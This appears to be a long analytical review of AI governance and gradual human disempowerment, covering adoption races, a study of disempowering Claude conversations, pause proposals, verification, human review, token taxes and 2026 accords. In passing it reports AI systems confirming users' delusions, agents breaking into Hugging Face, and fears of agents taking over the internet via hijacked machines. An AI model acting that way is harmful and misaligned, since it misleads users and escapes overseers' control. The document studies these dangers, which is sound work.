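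In their explanation, established industries threatened by new technology lobby for restrictions, and leaders often give in. Milner and Solstad cite an earlier estimate that such lobbying accounts for half of the observed variation in how technologies spread. Leaders become less willing to give in when they fear that a technologically backward country will be open to attack or coercion. In 1931 Joseph Stalin said that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up or "go under".

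This fear of falling behind is stronger when economic and military strength is spread more evenly among states, because governments then face more competition for position than when a few states hold most of it. The researchers found that countries adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated, and that the changes in concentration came before the changes in adoption. Government policies to promote technology were also linked to worries about foreign competition.

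The finding supports Dafoe's theory that competition pushes states to adopt technology, but it contradicts the idea that the push is always equally strong. For long periods, governments could protect domestic opponents of a technology with tolerable consequences. The study also measures only how fast countries adopted, so it cannot show what happened to the slow ones. And although a threatened state could respond by building railways or by buying AI for its army, AI may take decisions away from the officials who order it, which railways did not do.

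Applying the result to AI is difficult because the US and China dominate its development, while military and economic power is more widely spread. Leaders' statements suggest that the pressure is high. *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (Axios, 2025) reports that the American vice president, JD Vance, said at a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and that European leaders expressed similar views. Pichai told the same audience that the biggest risk could be missing out. Public bodies without foreign rivals behave differently. Some school districts, for example, banned students from using AI.

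### People who ask AI what to do

Consumers face the least pressure of these groups. Nobody orders them to ask a chatbot for marriage advice, and they seldom have a rival who will benefit if they don't. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such voluntary use can still leave people with less control over their own lives. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic at the time, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

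They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. For example, someone who cares about a forest might ask AI to write a public comment on plans to clear it. If the comment misrepresents their view and they send it anyway, they are disempowered, even though they could have written a better one themselves. Losing a skill does not count by itself. A sailor who can no longer steer by the stars is not disempowered if satellite navigation still gets them to the right port.

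A person's real values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They had AI classify 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer service from one week in December 2025, and did not read users' chats themselves. In a test, more than 95% of the AI's ratings were within one point of human ratings on a four-point scale from none to severe.

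The most common severe cases, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude agreed with users who believed there were elaborate plots against them. Severe cases in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude were less common, but each kind occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

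With moderate cases included, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% in those about software. Some conversations also contained evidence of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, often acting on it, and in 0.018% they had acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and regretted it immediately.

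The researchers also studied a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. The share also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects cannot explain the whole increase. New Claude models came out shortly before the sharpest rise, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people giving ratings had changed.

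Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they did not know the beliefs were false. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values, which they often noticed and regretted. A company that trained its models simply to please users could therefore make the problem worse. In a test with artificial prompts, a model used to score answers in Anthropic-style training neither favored nor penalized disempowering replies.

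This supports the argument that people can give up some control because they want to, even when nobody orders them to and they face no competitor. It also weakens the comparison with firms, since people who hold back in their private lives may lose nothing. Competition could still press people to use AI at work. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams win while their human members pass on judgements that are not their own, important work could gradually stop reflecting what anybody values. Career decisions were the second most common subject in which users handed over their actions, but a transcript can't show whether a job applicant used Claude because other applicants did.

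The study is limited evidence about society as a whole because it covers one company's product and counts conversations rather than people. If each user had 500 conversations a year and the 0.076% were spread at random, 32% of users would have at least one severe conversation of that kind each year, which would be a small but widespread risk. If the same conversations all belonged to people who had 50 of them each, fewer than 1% of users would be affected, but the problem would be serious for them.

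The researchers also did not compare Claude with other things that can distort beliefs, such as a flattering friend or a bad horoscope. Gradual disempowerment concerns a different kind of harm, the loss of jobs, savings and votes. Someone could take poor romantic advice from a chatbot without losing any of these, while a person who never used AI could lose all three.

### Displacement is the part that nobody has measured

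The evidence that people who hold back from AI are displaced is strongest where someone can order them to use it. Employers can require staff to use AI and have dismissed people who refused. Managers chose to dismiss them, though, and could have kept them by changing the policy. The studies of programmers support the narrower claim that AI makes adopters more productive, at least at some stages of their work. Historically, fear of rivals has made governments adopt technology faster, but only intermittently.

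There is much less evidence that firms or states will be ruined if they hold back. In the game with two insurers, the result depended on how much a firm lost by holding back alone. Nobody has measured that loss for real firms. If a regulator or trade union delayed AI in some companies but not in similar ones, researchers could measure it by comparing the two groups' prices, customers and survival over several years. Simply comparing adopters with everyone else would mislead, because well-run companies may both adopt sooner and grow faster for other reasons.

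Data on how often organisations stop using AI, and what they lose by stopping, would also help show how strong the pressure is. If many could return to human staff without losing business, the pressure would be weaker than executives say. But if hardly any could go back, even among those that regretted adopting AI, dependence would explain continued use better than enthusiasm would.

Armies have records that could settle part of the argument about human review, including how long officers spent on each target, what they could see and how often they rejected one. To study individuals, researchers would need to follow the same people for years and ask why they use AI. Giving a randomly chosen group an AI assistant earlier than the rest would help separate its effects from the problems that led people to use it.

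All these measurements would need to be repeated often. The data on programmers end in spring 2026 or earlier, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled between July and November. A firm that could safely ignore AI in April may have found it riskier to do so by the end of the year.

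## Whether governance can prevent these outcomes

Governments have to make policy even though nobody knows how much a firm or a state would lose by holding back from AI. They could slow AI development, restrict its adoption, or limit the harm that follows. If a benefits office may soon let software decide who receives money, for example, the government could slow the development of systems able to do the work, require an official to decide every claim, or let the software decide and guarantee claimants an income and a right of appeal. Slowing development could prevent the widest range of harms, but it needs agreement among rival companies and eventually rival states, whereas a single city council could require human decisions in its own offices.

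### Slowing development

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei writes that he used to see little point in a pause. Models in 2023 were so weak, he argues, that studying them to learn how to control dangerous ones would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He had changed his mind by September 2026, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger, though he doesn't want companies to stop training models.

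His plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of continuous access employees have, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks this way. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They will need government help, because some forms of cooperation between competitors are legally risky. Third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and that OpenAI soon promised to admit evaluators too. Until a government makes this access compulsory, evaluators can expose a company that breaks its word but can't stop it.

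TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* reported that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI business backed Amodei within hours. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself. Anthropic was then leading the race and preparing to go public, and a limit on everyone's speed tends to protect the leader. That is a good reason for someone other than the leading companies to set the limits, though it doesn't make the plan wrong.

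OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limiting how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and requiring developers to prove their safeguards are adequate before they pass each new threshold. The company says it paused training of its most capable models in September, which significantly hurt its competitive position, without knowing whether other laboratories worked to similar standards. It would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity is easy to measure but doesn't fully capture how dangerous a model is. Training can make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text, and a thousand copies working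 together have the same perplexity as one. OpenAI would therefore also use other tests, which companies could disagree about.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI..." (November 2026). A law would bind even companies that have not agreed to voluntary limits. But both houses of Congress would have to pass it, and it would then need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. President Trump dismissed Amodei's much milder proposal, saying "whoever wins with AI wins".

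The ban's effect would also depend on its definitions. Reason's headline states the main objection, that the list of precursors would cover systems people already use. A narrower list would let laboratories build systems that fall just short of the definition. In November Casar called a ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress. That ban would cover less, but regulators would still have to decide how much AI can help build its successors when it already writes most of the laboratories' code.

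### Checking on China, and being checked

American law can't stop a Chinese laboratory, so any lasting limit on the pace of AI development needs China's agreement and a way for each country to check on the other. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and suggested that tracking compute and energy use could make it workable. Inspectors could find the largest data centres, count the specialised chips inside, which only a few factories can make, and compare the total with the manufacturers' sales.

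Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. The same data centre can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions with a permitted one, and inspectors can't easily tell which without examining software that both countries regard as a military and commercial secret. A hidden site might also escape notice. If each monthly inspection had a one-in-five chance of finding it, the site would have about a 26% chance of going undetected for six months. How much that matters depends on whether a six-month lead would be decisive.

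Better algorithms would weaken the agreement every year. Between 2014 and 2023 they cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by roughly two-thirds a year. If that continued under a treaty that banned training runs above a fixed amount of compute, after four years a cheat could match the performance of the first year's largest permitted run with about an eightieth of the chips. The countries would have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

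China also needs a reason to sign. Amodei wants to restrict its access to advanced chips so that a slowdown doesn't let it overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his proposal an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony", Alberto reports. China might understandably hesitate to admit foreign inspectors under an agreement partly intended to keep it behind the United States.

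In his Mint article, the economist Kaushik Basu draws the opposite lesson from nuclear weapons. The United States, the only country to have used atomic bombs in war, did so when no other country had them, and restraint took hold after the Soviet Union acquired them. On this view, China might be a better partner in an agreement if it were more equal to the United States. But in several of the race models, rivals who know they are close take less care over safety, so equality could make the race more dangerous if negotiations failed. Basu thinks the United States should hold back somewhat even without an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports him if the danger is great enough, because the leader then gains by slowing down, regardless of what its rival does.

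### Keeping people in the decision

Measures that govern AI adoption need far less agreement. A parliament can require that only judges pass prison sentences, and a hospital can require that only doctors make diagnoses. Since 2018, the European Union's data protection law has given people the right, with exceptions, to refuse important decisions that software makes alone. People enforce this right by complaining to a regulator or going to court.

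Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face told CBS News that technology companies usually try to make their systems frictionless, and that some "strategic friction" would be better. She means keeping people involved at steps chosen in advance, because an obstacle can make them notice something they would otherwise miss. A system's developer or the organisation using it can add the friction. For example, a hospital's software might hide the AI's diagnosis until the doctor has entered their own. This takes longer, but the doctor stays in practice and can't simply agree with the AI.

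Such a rule could fail if human approval becomes a formality. The Indian Express' *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* warns that "human in the loop" can become a reassuring phrase, because someone may be legally responsible for a decision but have very little control if they can't understand it, test it or intervene in time. There is evidence of this at the software company that He and colleagues studied, where people approved nearly half of all changes in April 2026 without writing a comment.

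An organisation can measure how well its human reviewers catch an AI system's mistakes. Suppose the system decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 5% of them wrong. If officials overturn only 50 decisions, they have caught at most a tenth of the 500 mistakes. The office may not know the true error rate, but it can insert claims with known mistakes to see how many officials catch, much as airports test baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to their scans. It can also limit the workload, since an official who reviews 240 claims in an eight-hour day has only two minutes for each.

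Courts can also examine whether the person who signed off on a decision really made it. In 2023 the EU's highest court considered a case about a German company that calculates credit scores, which banks use to accept or refuse customers. It ruled that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the bank relies on it heavily, even when an employee formally makes the choice.

More troublingly, formal safeguards may encourage delegation. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, calls this "legitimacy laundering". People see that an office records and reviews their objections, so they accept more automation and fail to notice that the objections almost never succeed. Publishing the success rate would help, though somebody would still have to act on it. A rule also works better if it binds every competitor, as in the game with two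 insurers. Such a rule is easy to arrange for courts and benefits offices, which have no foreign rivals, but very hard to arrange for armies.

### Taxing AI, sharing it and measuring its influence

If AI takes over most work, governments can still try to limit the harm. In March 2026, Irwin and colleagues proposed a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI. A token is a word or part of a word, and AI companies commonly charge by the number of tokens a model processes. Suppose the tax is 10% and a student in Greece uses an AI tutor that runs on American servers. If the tutor processes 5 million tokens in a year at $10 per million, the bill is $50 and the Greek government receives $5. A tax on profits might bring Greece nothing, because the company could report its profits elsewhere.

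Businesses would pay no token tax on AI they use in production, because the tax is meant to fall on final consumers and avoid discouraging investment. This exemption seriously weakens the tax as a way to replace lost taxes on wages. If an insurer dismisses a clerk who paid $15,000 a year in tax and spends $5,000 on tokens instead, the token tax raises nothing. Even if the tax covered the insurer, a 10% rate would raise only $500, and replacing the clerk's tax would require a 300% rate. Irwin and colleagues also prefer taxing tokens to taxing computation, because more efficient models would need less computation for the same work. But their tax is a percentage of the price, so its revenue would also fall if competition halved the price of tokens.

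Cloud companies, whose computers run most models, would collect the figures. They would first try to verify token counts from outside the model. If that failed, they would charge a standard rate based on the average use of similar models, an idea borrowed from Norway's oil taxes. As a last resort, auditors would examine the model's inner workings. Nobody yet has a reliable way to do the first two steps, and a firm that runs a freely available model on its own machines could avoid the system.

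A government could introduce a token tax alone, but the United States has threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its digital companies, and it might do so again. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a group of countries act together. They also suggest passing the law early, before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens, but not collecting the tax until AI profits become very large.

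Another option is to share ownership of compute, since almost all income eventually goes to its owners in Restrepo's model. A public fund could buy part of the world's compute and pay everyone a dividend. In the last row of the earlier table, where work earns 1% of income, a fund that owned 5% of the compute would pay each person $100,000 a year. People could also receive the compute itself, as Sam Altman proposed in 2024 when he suggested that everyone might get a share of a future model's computing capacity to use, sell or give away.

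A national fund needs only one legislature's consent, but a worldwide one would need the few countries that have most of the chips to share them. Chips also wear out or become obsolete. If they lost 30% of their value each year and the fund spent all its income, only 17% of the original value would be left after five years. And people may sell what they receive. In the 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, many sold theirs cheaply, and a small group soon controlled much of the country's industry. A ban on selling would prevent this, but people then couldn't sell even in an emergency.

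Kulveit and colleagues most want to protect human influence, which income alone doesn't guarantee. They propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws, since people can't control laws they don't understand. They would require human oversight of critical decisions and might restrict AI's ownership of assets. They also want faster and more representative democratic processes, and AI delegates that faithfully argue for the people they represent.

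Any statistics office could begin collecting such figures next year. Mitchell objects that measurement achieves nothing unless someone acts on it. A legislature could address this by setting thresholds in advance that require action. For example, a ministry might have to hire more reviewers if officials overturn fewer than half of the planted errors. The broader proposals are much vaguer about enforcement. They also ask the state to protect people from companies, which gives more responsibility to a state that may itself need its citizens less.

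### What governments and companies have agreed so far

As of early December 2026, the main American measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September. It calls for four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all. It isn't legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign.

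Reuters reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026) that the companies must set up their teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore be hired before there are standards to apply. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also names no common auditor or testing method.

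Three other major proposals are before Congress, and Transformer compares them in "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none has become law.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
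- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). High-risk uses include hiring, credit and access to public benefits. One postponed requirement is that people be able to understand such a system well enough to override or stop it.

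The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is broader and weaker. Six countries and ten companies signed it on 9 November, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. It has no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (The Next Web, "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth", November 2026).

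Almost none of this addresses the loss of human influence. The American measures and the Paris Call are mostly about models that behave dangerously or help people do so. A company could comply fully with the accord while selling safe systems that replaced all its customers' staff. The AI Act's oversight duty comes closest, since it protects a person's ability to overrule software in decisions that shape other people's lives, but it doesn't limit how much an organisation may automate. A ban on superintelligence, or the SAFE AI Act's limits on the growth of capabilities, could delay the loss of influence, though neither is designed to prevent it.

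### The November dispute over handing over decisions

In late November, the leaders of the AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand over decisions to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to such systems. Her sources, who were familiar with internal discussions, compared the change to the adoption of self-driving cars, where refusing to use the machines starts to look irrational once they are clearly safer.

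Rival executives commented without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called acceptance of a handover "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", but added that not everyone who holds it thinks the outcome would be good.

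Mills also collected Amodei's past remarks. In February, Amodei had said of life-and-death decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, though he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

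Amodei answered the same day in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints in full. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that "turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea". He thinks self-determination matters more than efficiency, so the old argument that autocrats decide faster than democracies fails, and it fails for AI too. He distinguishes this from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug, which he thinks has both benefits and dangers. He accused some rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" for repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products.

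Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks. That is mostly fair, though he defended his remark about autonomous weapons by pointing out that Anthropic had refused to let the government use its current models for them.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", the same words Altman had used earlier that month. Neither said much about the possibility that automating tasks could hand over government piece by piece. Software that drafts a budget, ranks the spending requests and writes the minister's briefing may leave the minister with little to do but sign. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, Ball describes a similar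 process, much like Critch's production web, in which people lose control of commerce although nobody advocated it.

Zvi accepts that Amodei has been consistent, but argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that no AI company has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligent systems. Apart from not building them, he knows of no alternative to a handover that isn't at least as bad. He considers OpenAI's proposed limit on how far AI may surpass people at least the beginning of an answer. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control, but it has not yet said where the limit should be.

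### Acting too late, or for the wrong reasons

All these measures depend on governments acting in time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If the length of the tasks AI can do keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow 32-fold in the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act's measures start.

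Sahoo sees a deeper problem than slowness in "policy myopia", the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect larger dangers that aren't visible yet. He expects this tendency to reinforce itself. AI systems that choose what people see will favour whatever is most upsetting, so politicians will rush from one emergency to the next. Experts in long-term problems will be moved to emergency work or leave. As officials lose the ability to judge AI's recommendations, they will delegate more, and the systems will keep applying values people gave them years earlier.

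His model describes human capacity to question AI as a number that changes each year:

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions delegated − 0.09 if people don't use their skills).

If an institution delegates every decision and its staff stop practising, its capacity falls by 17% a year and more than halves in four years. If it delegates half its decisions and staff stay in practice, capacity takes about 17 years to halve. In the simulations, institutions without safeguards pass the point of no return after about 18 years. Formal rights to challenge decisions delay this to 25 years, and protected budgets for long-term work to 38 years.

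The simulations are weak evidence that decline is inevitable, because their formula includes nothing that could raise an institution's capacity, such as hiring or retraining. The rate at which unused skills fade is also doubtful. One of the studies Sahoo cites for it is about verbal short-term memory and argues that such memories don't decay with time. The mechanism is plausible and fits what Mitchell says about lost skills, but the simulated dates are unreliable.

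Sahoo's remedies are more useful than his forecast. He would require a supermajority to change the budgets of institutions that work on long-term dangers. He would also reserve some major decisions for human deliberation, even if AI would decide better, because people who never deliberate forget how. He admits that both measures would be wasteful. Many countries already accept something similar when they let independent central banks set interest rates to keep them out of electoral politics. But mistakes in a protected budget would be hard to correct, and Sahoo also worries about locking in the values of 2026.

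Governments can also move quickly when frightened, as they did in the pandemic, and the accord came less than three weeks after Amodei's essay. That speed is more encouraging for disasters than for gradual disempowerment, which may never cause an emergency. Laws that take effect automatically when a measurement crosses a set level would help with slow changes, if legislators pass them while they still understand what the measurement means.

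### An enforcer with too much power

A body strong enough to stop an AI race would have to know who owns every large collection of chips, see what the chips are running and be able to shut them down. Whoever controlled it could spare a favoured company, spy on rivals, or keep the most powerful AI for itself. *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI*, an article in the student magazine The Harvard Salient, reports that Ball has suggested restricting knowledge about advanced AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry, and objects that this could produce a government-run monopoly. Such a monopoly would give a few people power over everyone else, even though the measure was meant to keep humanity in control.

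Leaving the companies alone does not protect against concentrated power. Basu thinks the most realistic danger is that a few very rich people will use AI to create a worldwide dictatorship, and he wants a special tax on their wealth. Amodei has also warned that AI laboratories might seize power. Power over AI will probably be concentrated somewhere, so whether anyone can restrain the people who hold it matters more than who they are.

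An international authority could inspect AI systems without owning any, just as the IAEA inspects nuclear facilities without having nuclear weapons. OpenAI's 2023 proposal would have confined such an authority to the most dangerous systems, leaving smaller projects alone and letting each country decide what AI may say. Governments could limit the authority further by forbidding it to train models, requiring a court's approval before it shuts anything down, and sending inspectors from rival countries together so that none could easily hide what they found.

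An AI authority modeled on the IAEA may be too weak to enforce its rules. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon four years later. The agency can report a violation to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. A similar AI authority could hardly dominate either country, but it also couldn't force them to comply, and their compliance matters most.

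A slowdown would also threaten liberty least in its early years. While dangerous models need enormous data centres, inspectors can monitor a few hundred sites and leave everyone else alone. If better algorithms let a small company, and later a household, build equally capable models, the authority would have to monitor far more people to enforce the same limit. A government that wants a slowdown therefore has reason to use the early years to find protections that will still work when the necessary chips are too widespread to count easily.
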